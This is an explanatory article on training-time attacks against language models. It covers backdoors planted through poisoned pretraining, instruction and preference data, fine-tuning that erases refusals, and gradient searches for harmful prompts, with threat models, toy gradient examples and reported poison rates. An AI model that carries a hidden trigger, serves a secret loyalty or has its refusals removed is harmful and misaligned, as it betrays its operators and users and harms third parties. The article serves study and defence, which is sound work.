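# Training-time attacks on large language models: backdoor poisoning, alignment erasure and gradient-based attacks

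## How a language model is trained and where it can be tampered with

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. By predicting repeatedly, it can write prose, answer questions or issue commands to other software. Its behaviour comes from training, in which a developer feeds it trillions of words and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the predictions improve. To prepare a training-time attack, an attacker needs access at some point to the training data, the training procedure or the weights. Attackers can plant hidden behaviour with poisoned data, remove safety behaviour with further training, or compute an attack from the model's gradients. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) orders attacks by the access they require and places training-time attacks among those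 that require the most. But the access required varies a lot with the stage of training. Anyone can publish a web page that a crawler might pick up, while very few people can edit the weights of a commercial model.

### Tokens, weights and loss

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words. Text in other languages is split more finely. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In their example, after "so long and thanks for", the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process.

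The weights are the numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. Strictly, weights are one of two kinds of parameter, but people commonly use "the weights" to mean all of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Training also needs a single number for how bad a prediction was, called the loss. For next-token prediction it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

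loss = −ln p(actual next token)

If the text continued with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it continued with "that", the loss is about 2.53. The loss for a whole document is the average across its positions. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is whatever comes next. This makes web text usable as training data, but it also means that everyone who writes for the web provides some of the answers that models are trained to predict.

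### The gradient step

The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − η × (gradient for that weight)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A toy model has two weights, a and b, which are the scores for the only two possible next tokens, "yes" and "no". The probability of "yes" is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Both weights start at 0, so each token has probability 0.5. If the next token in the training text is "yes", the loss is 0.69. The gradient of the loss is p(yes) − 1 = −0.5 for a and p(no) = 0.5 for b. With a learning rate of 1, the step changes a to 0.5 and b to −0.5, which raises the probability of "yes" to 0.73 and lowers the loss to 0.31. Real training updates billions of weights at once, averaging the gradient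 over many documents per step. The update doesn't depend on who wrote the text or why, so a poisoned example changes the weights in the same way as a clean one.

Each training step has a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass runs the tokens through the network to produce the probabilities, then computes the loss from them. The backward pass works back from the loss through the same calculations, using the chain rule to compute a gradient for every weight. The simplified training loop in *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, a coding tutorial, takes a few lines of code to compute the loss, compute the gradients, update the weights and repeat.

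Chatting with a finished model runs only forward passes. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever the model picks up from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends, because no weight has changed. A backward pass requires the weights, because the derivatives depend on them, so someone who can only send text to a hosted model cannot run one. Someone who has the weights can also compute derivatives with respect to the input, which show how to change a prompt to lower a loss of their choosing without altering the model.

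### From web crawl to base model

Developers of closed models disclose little about how they train them. The fullest public account of a training pipeline covers Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which released its data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. These held 252.6 billion documents. The team filtered out spam and adult sites, non-English pages, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repetition, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion.

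A classifier then scored the surviving pages for quality, and the team sampled the better ones more often. In one illustrative sampling curve, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each. The team then added academic PDFs, code from GitHub, mathematical pages and Wikipedia, which brought the mix to 5.9 trillion tokens.

These filters remove junk well, but none checks whether a page's claims are true, who wrote it, or why.

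Pretraining runs gradient steps over this mix. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on as many as 1,024 processors. The 47 days include two shorter stages, one on 100 billion tokens of more selective material with a large share of mathematics and code, and one that taught the model to handle long documents. The model that results from all these stages is called a base model.

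The public, including site owners, forum posters and people who upload code, in effect supplies the pretraining data, while the developer keeps control of the weights. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker in this position, who can insert documents into the pretraining text but knows nothing about the training recipe. The developer then carries out every later stage with clean data.

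### Post-training

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a request. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced a similar request about gravity. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three stages. The stages below are in the order used for Olmo 3, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order for a more recent model.

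In supervised fine-tuning, which comes first, the model trains on pairs of prompts and responses. The next-token loss is the same as before, but it is computed only on the response tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons step by step before answering, trained on 2.27 million such pairs. Some of the prompts came from logged conversations between real users and chatbots, and many others came from public datasets. Other developers' models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated many of the responses. The team chose each source, then relied mainly on automatic filters to check individual examples. Someone who contributes to a public dataset, or who controls a model that generates responses, could therefore insert malicious examples into the training data.

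Preference tuning uses a prompt with two responses, one marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected", and makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs themselves. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) contrasts it with older practice, in which developers first trained a separate model to score responses. People or other models can mark the responses. The Olmo 3 Think team didn't have responses ranked, but took the chosen one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of the size, assuming the larger model would do better. Only the marks determine which response training favors, so swapping them in a pair pushes the weights in the wrong direction.

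The last stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes several answers to one problem, a checking program scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so training raises the probability of each right answer with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of each wrong one with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every score equals the average and the problem has no effect on training.

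At this stage, outsiders can supply mostly problems and ways to check the answers, such as reference answers in mathematics and test cases in programming. Open-ended chat has no such check, so Ettinger and colleagues had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 1. Whoever writes the tests or provides the grader influences the weights without writing any responses. Throughout all three stages, only the developer has direct access to the weights.

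### Refusals

A refusal is a reply that declines a request, typically because the model classifies the request as harmful. Models learn to refuse mainly from post-training examples. Jurafsky and Martin show one from supervised fine-tuning in which the prompt asks how to obtain someone's social security number, and the target response is an apology and an explanation that doing so without consent is illegal. They also reproduce a preference pair in which a parent asks the model to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter. The chosen response is a refusal, and the rejected one complies.

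Such material is a small part of the whole. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, prompts from safety datasets make up about 4% of the supervised examples, and in the preference data about 6%. The reinforcement learning mix has no safety category at all. (Oddly, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the team's safety tests still rose during that stage, from 65.3 to 68.8, and reached 83.6 after a much longer run.)

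A model learns to refuse requests late in training, when it already has nearly all its knowledge. Developers may also filter toxic pages out of the pretraining text, but a base model trained on fewer toxic pages has still had little training in refusing. Refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, so any later gradient step can shift them.

### Release, adapters and fine-tuning services

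At release, the developer decides who gets the weights. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, alter them and publish the altered copy. Most open-weight releases include only the final weights. Instella-MoE's developers, like Olmo's, also published a checkpoint from every major training stage, so an outside examiner can find out when a suspicious behaviour first appeared.

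Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Full fine-tuning can update every weight, which takes a lot of memory. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In LoRA, the best-known kind, the addition to a large grid of weights is the product of two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin grids of 4,096 by 8 together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Users can keep the adapter as a separate file and load it alongside the model, or merge it into the weights permanently.

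Because adapter files are small, people share them freely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe this open sharing as commonplace and list backdoored adapters on public platforms as one route of attack. The victim installs the weight change by merging the adapter, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads training examples, the provider runs the gradient steps on its own machines, and the customer can then query the resulting model. The customer cannot see the weights or gradients, but chooses the data that determine how the weights change. The provider can inspect the uploads and test the result, which it cannot do when someone downloads a model and trains it on their own hardware.

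### Attack success rate and Pass@k

Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model behaves as the attacker intended. For a backdoor, the test cases are prompts that contain the trigger. For the erasure of refusals, they are harmful requests, and the attack succeeds when the model answers a request that the original model would have declined.

The measured success rate depends on what counts as a success and when the model is tested. Hu and colleagues tested their models after every training stage on sets of about 1,000 prompts, and counted a success whenever the output contained a command to download and run the attacker's script. The rate was low straight after pretraining, because the base model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts, and the backdoor emerged only after supervised fine-tuning. A clean result on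 a base model is therefore weak evidence that an assistant built from it will be free of the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Models trained without poisoned data never produced it, with or without the trigger.

The measurement also depends on chance, because a model usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Under Pass@k, each prompt gets k attempts and counts as a success if any of them succeeds. Hu and colleagues report Pass@32, arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success.

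That is a fair way to describe the danger, but it makes for large numbers. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and an attack that works 2% of the time has a Pass@32 of 48%. Running the formula backwards is riskier. For one of their triggers, Hu and colleagues report a Pass@32 of 10.5% in their largest model after all training. If every prompt were equally susceptible, that would mean about one success in 290 attempts. It could also mean that roughly a tenth of the prompts succeed nearly every time and the rest never do. Only the single-attempt rate, which they report separately, can tell these two cases apart.

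## Describing the attacker: access, aims and the three families of attack

A threat model describes who an attacker is, what they can access, what they know and what they want. Applying a result about training-time attacks requires one, because an attack that works for someone who chose the training settings may fail for someone who only published a web page. Researchers make very different assumptions about attackers. They also sort attacks into families differently, so one name can cover quite different dangers.

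### Writing a threat model

Hu and colleagues give an unusually complete threat model for their web author, who can only add documents to the pretraining text. The documents can have any content but can make up at most 0.1% of that text. The attacker doesn't know the training recipe or how the developer will package the finished model, including its chat format and its system prompt (the standing instructions an application puts ahead of the user's text). The attacker wants an agent, meaning a model that issues commands to a computer, to run the attacker's command when the trigger appears in its input and to behave normally otherwise.

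The researchers assume only that this attacker's poisoned documents reach the corpus, at random positions. A real web author can't count on that. The Olmo 3 team's filters and deduplication, for example, kept only about one document in 26.

Experimenters simulating an attacker should also use only what that attacker could know. Some of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents are mock conversations, and the team left out the deployed model's own chat format because a web author couldn't know it. However, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. This assumption lets researchers check that the attack works for that procedure, but the success rates they report are for an attacker who has that knowledge.

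The usual terms for how much an attacker knows come from computer security. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries, and a gray-box attacker is anywhere in between. For fine-tuning, Li and colleagues separately consider how well the attacker knows the victim's task and data, the training configuration and the defences. This is more useful in practice because someone who supplies training data may know the task perfectly but know nothing about the defences.

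For a backdoor to work, its trigger must also appear in the model's input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes backdoors in classifiers as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data that the model receives in use. Hu and colleagues show that a language-model backdoor can work without control of the input. One of their triggers is a string that never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker has to plant it where the agent will read it, for instance on a web page. The other is text that appears on the target's machines anyway, so the attacker has nothing left to do after publishing the poisoned pages. This second trigger also worked more often.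 A threat model for a backdoor should therefore state who supplies the trigger.

*PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned instruction data, describes an attacker who can insert a small number of prompts and responses into an otherwise clean dataset for supervised fine-tuning. They can't change the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the examples, and they have no access to the system prompt. The attacker wants the model to include content of their choice in its answers to one kind of task. They must also keep its answers to all other tasks about as good as those of a cleanly trained model, because a drop in quality could give the attack away.

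### What attackers want

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' aims into four groups: making the system unusable for others, making it produce output that serves the attacker, obtaining private or restricted information, and removing the owner's restrictions on its output. They added the last aim, which they call misuse enablement, for generative models. They list backdoors under three of the four aims, so you can't infer the attacker's aim just from finding a backdoor.

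In *AI Integrity*, a report on risks to the US government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, and they expect ordinary performance tests to detect it fairly easily. A subverted model works well but serves the attacker. The mildest form of subversion they describe is a political bias, which standard evaluations can also detect. A backdoor is harder to find because the behaviour stays hidden until the trigger appears. The most serious form is a secret loyalty, in which the model would look for ways to advance the attacker's interests in any situation, without a trigger.

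Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness and independence needed for a full secret loyalty, but researchers have already built limited versions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tests detection methods on models trained to have a narrow secret loyalty. If such a loyalty affects behaviour only in certain situations, it is a backdoor, and those situations are its unusually broad trigger.

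Some aims fit none of the usual families. Li and colleagues describe a privacy attack in which the attacker alters a model's weights before releasing it. After a victim fine-tunes the model on private records, the attacker can query it to tell whether a particular record was among them, more accurately than if the weights hadn't been altered. The model's answers needn't change in any way a user would notice, and its refusals can remain intact.

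Attackers usually have secondary aims, such as avoiding detection or making the effect survive later training. Researchers use "stealth" loosely. Fendley and colleagues found researchers using it for poisoned data that is hard to spot, for poisoning only a small share of the data, and for leaving normal performance unchanged. They propose measuring the stealth of the data separately from the stealth of the model. The distinction matters to anyone who checks a downloaded model, because they will probably never see the training data and will have to look for traces of the attack in the model itself.

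### Three families and the backward pass

In the first version of their survey, from July 2024, Verma and colleagues assume that a training-time attacker has the weights, the training procedure and enough computing power to poison the data and tune the model. They divide the attacks into backdoor attacks, alignment erasure and gradient-based attacks. In the gradient-based attack they describe, a safety classifier scores the model's response, and the attacker runs a backward pass through both the classifier and the model. The gradients show how to change the prompt to make the response more harmful.

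Verma and colleagues separate training-time attacks from inference-time attacks, in which the attacker also has the weights but lacks the computing power to fine-tune them. An inference-time attacker interferes only with the forward pass. For example, they can add a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. This pushes the answer in a chosen direction without changing the weights. Training-time attacks also involve the backward pass, so they need more computing power and are harder to carry out.

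The distinction between the two is simple, but the description of the attacker fits few real poisoners. Hu and colleagues' web author has no access to the weights, has no say in the training procedure and needs only enough computing power to write documents. The same is true of the data supplier in *PoisonForge*. Both attacks depend on a backward pass, but the victim runs it and pays for it.

This gap was easy to miss in 2024 because Verma and colleagues could find no work focused on backdoors planted during pretraining. They knew of a demonstration that outsiders can poison web-scale training data, but discussed it alongside attacks on the documents that a finished model reads in use. The 2025 version of their paper lists it in both places.

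Gradient-based attacks raise the opposite problem, because the attacker needs the weights but may never change them. GCG, the best-known gradient search for prompts, produces only text, and the model that receives it is the same one the developer released. For this reason Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, limit training-time attacks to poisoning and backdoors and treat GCG mainly as an attack on a model in use. Vassilev and colleagues likewise put gradient searches among "direct prompting" attacks, which attackers carry out by sending queries.

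Verma and colleagues split an attack into planning and execution, and class it by the highest level of access either phase requires. A gradient search needs the weights during planning, even though anyone can paste in the resulting prompt. Similarly, a backdoor attacker has to poison the data during planning but only has to send the trigger during execution.

The rule makes sense for deciding who should have access to the weights, but it is less useful for judging whether a model is exposed, because prompts found on one model often work on another. An attacker can run the search on an open-weight model and send the resulting prompt to a closed one. Verma and colleagues class this as a black-box attack because the attacker never had the target's weights, though they concede that the two methods are "quite similar". The same prompt can therefore count as a white-box or a black-box attack, depending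 on whether the gradients came from the target or from another model. Keeping a model's weights private does not make it safe from gradient-based attacks.

Two other placements look wrong by the survey's own standards. The 2024 version's gradient-based family includes some methods that train a separate prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that this kind of training needs only query access to the target. The backward-pass boundary also misses some changes to weights. Li and colleagues describe Arditi and colleagues' finding that refusals depend on a single direction in the model's activations, so removing this direction disables them. Verma and colleagues' 2025 version classifies this as an inference attack. But someone who has the weights can make the same change permanent by editing them, without any training, and anyone who downloads the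 edited copy gets a model that no longer refuses.

The families overlap mainly because each is named for a different aspect of an attack. "Backdoor" refers to when a behaviour appears, "alignment erasure" to what the model has lost, and "gradient-based" to how the attacker computed the attack. All three names would apply if an attacker used gradients to design poisoned examples that make a model stop refusing whenever a trigger is present. The names work well as labels, but an attack that fits one may also fit the others.

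### The 2025 revision

In the 2025 version of the survey, Verma and colleagues replaced the three families with two. Data-centric attacks corrupt the training data and need no direct access to the model, because routine training transfers the corruption to the weights. They include poisoning of pretraining and post-training data, and harmful fine-tuning. Model-centric attacks require access to the weights, and include gradient searches for prompts and tampering with weights or adapters. The class as a whole now requires access to "model weights and/or training data", so it includes an attacker who only publishes text on the web.

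The revision fixes the worst mismatch but creates a smaller one. It renames alignment erasure "harmful fine-tuning" and classifies it as data-centric. That fits a customer of a fine-tuning service, who supplies only data. But Verma and colleagues also include work in which researchers trained adapters on downloaded Llama models, with full access to the weights and control of the training. They also write that data-centric attacks are commonly known as backdoor attacks, although harmful fine-tuning needs no trigger.

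Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning by who controls the training procedure. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies data and the victim trains the model. In model poisoning, the attacker trains the model, perhaps with their own loss function, and gives the victim the result. This distinction is more practical for a defender because a victim of data poisoning can still inspect the dataset, while a victim of model poisoning has only the finished weights.

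### Rival classifications

Li and colleagues' 2026 survey covers only attacks that update a model's weights during or around fine-tuning. It excludes prompt-only attacks and mentions pretraining data poisoning only as background. The survey classifies attacks by whether the abnormal behaviour depends on some condition in the input. If it does, and the model otherwise behaves normally, the survey calls the attack a triggered backdoor. If safety behaviour changes across a broad range of inputs without a trigger, it calls this safety alignment drift. Li and colleagues prefer "drift" to "weakening" because a model can also start refusing harmless requests. The two can occur together, for instance when an attack plants a backdoor and also loosens the model's refusals in general.

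This division is useful because it concerns the finished model's behaviour, so an examiner can apply it without knowing the attack method. However, the examiner has to find the trigger first, because a backdoored model looks like a clean one until then.

Li and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of access. An attacker may be able to insert training data, read and change the weights directly, publish an adapter, or use a fine-tuning service as a customer. The literature most often assumes the first. Vassilev and colleagues group fine-tuning services with open weights under "model control", the ability to modify a model's parameters. This grouping obscures a difference that matters for defence, because only the provider of a service can reject an upload.

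The NIST taxonomy is stronger on attackers' aims. It treats poisoning as a supply-chain attack, which harms people who rely on someone else's data or model, and the removal of refusals by fine-tuning as misuse, which benefits the person doing it.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divides attacks into data poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks. This resembles Verma and colleagues' original division, but here "jailbreaks" means any prompt that gets past a model's safety rules, including prompts people write by hand without computing a gradient. The table shows where four attacks fall under the other schemes.

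| Attack | Verma and colleagues, 2024 | Verma and colleagues, 2025 | Li and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages that plant a trigger during pretraining | Backdoor attack | Data-centric: harmful pretraining | Outside the main scope | Data poisoning |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | Alignment erasure | Data-centric: harmful fine-tuning | Safety alignment drift | Fine-tuning circumvention |
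| A published adapter with a hidden trigger | Backdoor attack | Model-centric: adapters and tampering | Triggered backdoor | Model poisoning |
| A gradient search for a harmful prompt | Gradient-based attack | Model-centric: transparent jailbreak | Outside the scope | Direct prompting |

### Who can mount which attack

The next table compares seven kinds of attacker across the three original families of attack. Attackers who lack a model's weights can still use gradients from a different, open model. The table marks these attacks "by proxy", meaning that they have to carry over from the open model to the target.

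| Attacker | Backdoor | Alignment erasure | Gradient-based attack | Victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web author | Yes, if the developer collects the pages | Unlikely, except behind a trigger | By proxy | The developer and the model's users |
| Data supplier | Yes | Possible, but the developer's tests should notice | By proxy | The developer and the model's users |
| Fine-tuning customer | Yes, in the customer's own version | Yes, in the customer's own version | By proxy | The provider and people whom the answers harm; for a backdoor, the customer's users |
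| Downloader of open weights | Yes, in a copy that they republish | Yes | Yes | People whom the answers harm; for a backdoor, users of the copy |
| Adapter publisher | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the base model is open | Whoever loads the adapter, and their users |
| Insider at the developer | Yes, in the original | Yes, in the original or a copy | Yes | The developer and all the model's users |
| Weight thief | Only in a copy | Yes, in a copy | Yes | The developer and people whom the answers harm |

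A web author would struggle to erase refusals in general, because the developer teaches them after pretraining. A backdoor that switches refusals off is more plausible, and Banerjee and Aarne report a roughly similar case from 2025. They say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get past the model's safety rules.

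A thief who copies the weights can remove the refusals from the copy and use it to search for prompts that will work on the original, but can't alter the model that the developer's customers use. An insider who can change the weights or the training code can plant a backdoor in that model, so security measures that only prevent theft don't protect against this attack. An insider who can only read the weights is in much the same position as the thief.

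Verma and colleagues consider access to a model's internals or training data hard to obtain, so they expect attackers who manipulate either to be insiders or states. That assumption is fair for the original weights of a closed model. The other five attackers in the table need no special position, since they publish pages, contribute data, pay for a service, download a file or upload one.

A state can also combine several of these positions. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a Chinese intelligence service that steals credentials from engineers at an American AI company in 2028. The intruders use the credentials to learn how the company filters its data, without touching the weights, and then put poisoned code in public repositories. They have no more access to the training data than any other web author, but they have an insider's knowledge of how it is filtered. A company with separate threat models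 for outsiders and intruders could easily miss this attack.

### When the operator is the attacker

In most of the table, the victim is the model's operator or its users. With alignment erasure, the attacker is often the operator, who downloads an open-weight model or pays to fine-tune a closed one to make it stop refusing requests. The harm then falls on third parties, such as people targeted by a fraud that the altered model helps to write, and on any provider whose rules the operator has broken.

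Which defences can work depends on whether the model's operator is the victim or the attacker. The victim of a backdoor wants to find it and will run any available test. An operator who deliberately removed a model's refusals has no reason to test for their absence, will switch off any safeguard that runs on their own hardware, and can keep training until they succeed. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore rely only on protections built in before release, while the provider of a fine-tuning service has further chances to intervene.

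Fine-tuning on harmless data can also sometimes weaken or remove a model's refusals, with no attacker involved. The operator does not intend this and would welcome a test for it. A threat model that starts by identifying the attacker leaves this case out, so anyone who fine-tunes a model should add it separately.

Suppose a hospital wants to summarise patient notes with an open-weight model and an adapter from a public website. The possible attacker is the adapter's publisher, who may be anonymous. They set every weight in the adapter and could study the base model freely, so they are a white-box attacker with respect to the base model. They have probably never seen the hospital's notes or its system prompt. After publishing the adapter, they cannot insert text into the notes unless they are a patient or a supplier whose letters end up there. A useful trigger would therefore have to occur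 in the notes already, such as the name of a drug, and a plausible aim would be to slant the summaries that mention it.

Losing the model's refusals matters little to this hospital, since its staff have little reason to ask for anything a model should decline. It would become a serious concern if the hospital opened the model to the public as a chatbot, because strangers could then enter their own prompts, including ones found by running a gradient search against the base model on their own computers.

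## How poisoned training data creates a backdoor

The adapter publisher in the hospital example wants summaries that are slanted when they mention one drug and normal otherwise. Ordinary training can produce this behavior. If a few training examples have unusual answers and share a feature that the other examples lack, the model can fit all the training data by giving the unusual answer only when that feature is present.

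### The clean part and the poisoned part of the loss

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, write the loss for a backdoored model as a sum:

total loss = (average loss on clean examples) + λ × (average loss on poisoned examples)

The number λ sets how much the poisoned examples count. Only an attacker who runs the training can choose it. If the attacker only supplies data and the victim pools all the examples, λ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones.

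Take a toy chatbot that opens every reply with either "hello" or "ahoy". The attacker wants "ahoy" whenever the prompt contains the word "teapot". The model has two weights. The first, b, is its general leaning towards "ahoy", and the second, w, is an extra leaning that applies only when "teapot" is present:

p(ahoy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·t))

where t is 1 if the prompt contains "teapot" and 0 if it doesn't. The training set has 98 clean prompts without teapots, all answered "hello", and 2 poisoned prompts with teapots, both answered "ahoy".

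If the model ignores teapots (w = 0), it does best by giving "ahoy" a probability of 2% everywhere. Its loss is then 0.02 on each clean example and 3.91 on each poisoned one, or 0.098 on average. With b = −5 and w = 10, the probability of "ahoy" is 0.7% without a teapot and 99.3% with one, and the loss is about 0.007 on both kinds of example. This model, which uses the trigger, therefore has a lower average loss than any model that ignores it.

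Training learns the rule through the gradient for w, which for one example is (p(ahoy) − y) × t, where y is 1 if the right answer is "ahoy" and 0 otherwise. For a clean example t is 0, so the gradient is 0 and none of the 98 clean examples change w. For a poisoned example the gradient is p(ahoy) − 1. This starts at −0.5 and approaches −1 as the clean examples lower b, so w rises faster as the model gets better at saying "hello". Because w has no effect when t is 0, it can grow without changing the greeting on prompts without teapots, and a test set made up only of such prompts would not reveal the backdoor.

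In this toy model, both parts of the loss can fall almost to zero together, so a small λ delays learning of the rule but does not prevent it. Real networks separate the two parts less cleanly because most weights affect many behaviours, and training stops after a limited number of steps, so the share of poisoned data matters more.

### From stickers to human feedback

The idea comes from image recognition. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) starts from a hypothetical pair of networks, one that does the real task and one that detects the trigger, with a final step that overrides the first network's output when the trigger is detected. An attacker who can't change the network's design has to fit both jobs into one set of weights, and the paper shows that training on poisoned images does this. In one digit classifier, the trigger was a bright pixel in the corner of the image. The classifier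 mislabelled more than 99% of the marked digits as the attacker intended, and its error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the normal network.

They then trained a road-sign detector to classify stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs, which it did more than 90% of the time. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed within one percentage point of the original for two of the three stickers, but fell from 90.0% to 87.1% for the third. Inside this network, they found groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present, a real counterpart to the imagined second network.

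In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. They wanted the model to classify any text containing a trigger phrase as positive. They trained models of up to 11 billion parameters on ten classification datasets, put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of them, and tested on thirteen other tasks. For negative texts with the phrase, the error rate in the larger models reached nearly 100% on average, while accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change. About 100 poisoned examples, or 2% of the roughly 5,000 in the training set, were enough for a consistent effect.

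The backdoor also spread to tasks the attacker had never poisoned, because instruction tuning teaches a model to treat similar tasks alike. Wan and colleagues distinguish dirty-label poison, in which the answers are wrong, from clean-label poison, in which the answers are all correct and a human checker would approve them. The toy gradient shows why wrong answers work better. When a hostile review is labelled "positive", the model's prediction is far from the label, so p is near 0 and the trigger's weight moves almost as far as it can in one step.

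Poisoning human feedback is harder. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied the older form of preference training, in which a separate reward model scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Their attacker is an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the rankings corrupted a 7-billion-parameter reward model. With the secret word present, the share of pairs in which it scored the safer response higher fell from 73% to 43%. But at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor reached the finished chat model only when they poisoned about 5% of the data, roughly 2,100 rankings. For a backdoor limited to one harmful topic, 3% was enough.

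The difference arises because the attacker writes the answers in supervised fine-tuning but influences only the scores in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers. If the model rarely produces harmful answers, the corrupted reward model has few to reward. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates false rankings because honest annotators often disagree. When the attack succeeded, however, it worked on requests of every kind, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data produced no backdoor that carried over to new topics. Their setup favours the attacker by assuming that nobody checks the rankings and that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages.

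Direct preference optimization has no reward model, but it can teach a model to rank the attacker's response higher without making the model generate it reliably. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained on preference data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. A Qwen model gave the attacker's response the higher probability in 1.3% of the poisoned pairs before training and in 99.6% afterwards. The models produced such responses much less reliably when they wrote their own answers to new prompts. A likely reason is that the method compares only the two responses in each pair. If training raises the probability of one response from one in a trillion to one in a billion while the other stays at one in a hundred billion, the ranking flips, but the model would still almost never generate either.

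Poisoned examples don't have to contain the behaviour the attacker wants. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, trained models to respond to harmful requests that contained a trigger with only a single word of agreement. No answer in the training data was harmful, so a filter that looks for harmful answers would find none. On new requests with the trigger, Llama models often agreed and then went on to give a harmful answer, with success rates of up to about 80%. The effect levelled off after roughly 50 poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed and then stopped. Tan and colleagues describe the backdoor as a gate, because the Llama models could already write harmful answers and the poison taught them only when to start.

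The success rate of a backdoor that disables refusals should be compared with how often the model answered harmful requests before poisoning. BackdoorLLM (Li et al.) reports an average success rate of 89% for such backdoors in Mistral-7B-Instruct when the trigger was present, but the unmodified model already answered 84% of the same requests, so poisoning added little. Llama-2-13B-Chat answered about 11% before poisoning. Afterward, the rate was 90% with the trigger and 10% without it, which shows that the poisoning created a working backdoor.

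### Triggers from rare strings to ordinary text

In the toy model, t marks the presence of a word, but it could stand for any feature the network can compute from its input. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, separates explicit triggers, such as particular characters or sentences, from implicit ones, such as a writing style or sentence structure. Fendley and colleagues call a trigger concrete if the attacker creates it with a fixed edit to the text, and a meta-trigger if any text that meets some condition activates the backdoor.

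Rare strings were the obvious first choice of trigger because they never occur in clean data, so no clean example contradicts the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer. If the trigger is a topic, clean examples can also contain it and weaken that link. Suppose the trigger is gardening, and the training set contains 10 poisoned examples about gardening and 40 clean ones with normal answers. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, the model's loss is lowest when it gives the attacker's answer a probability of 10/50, or 20%.

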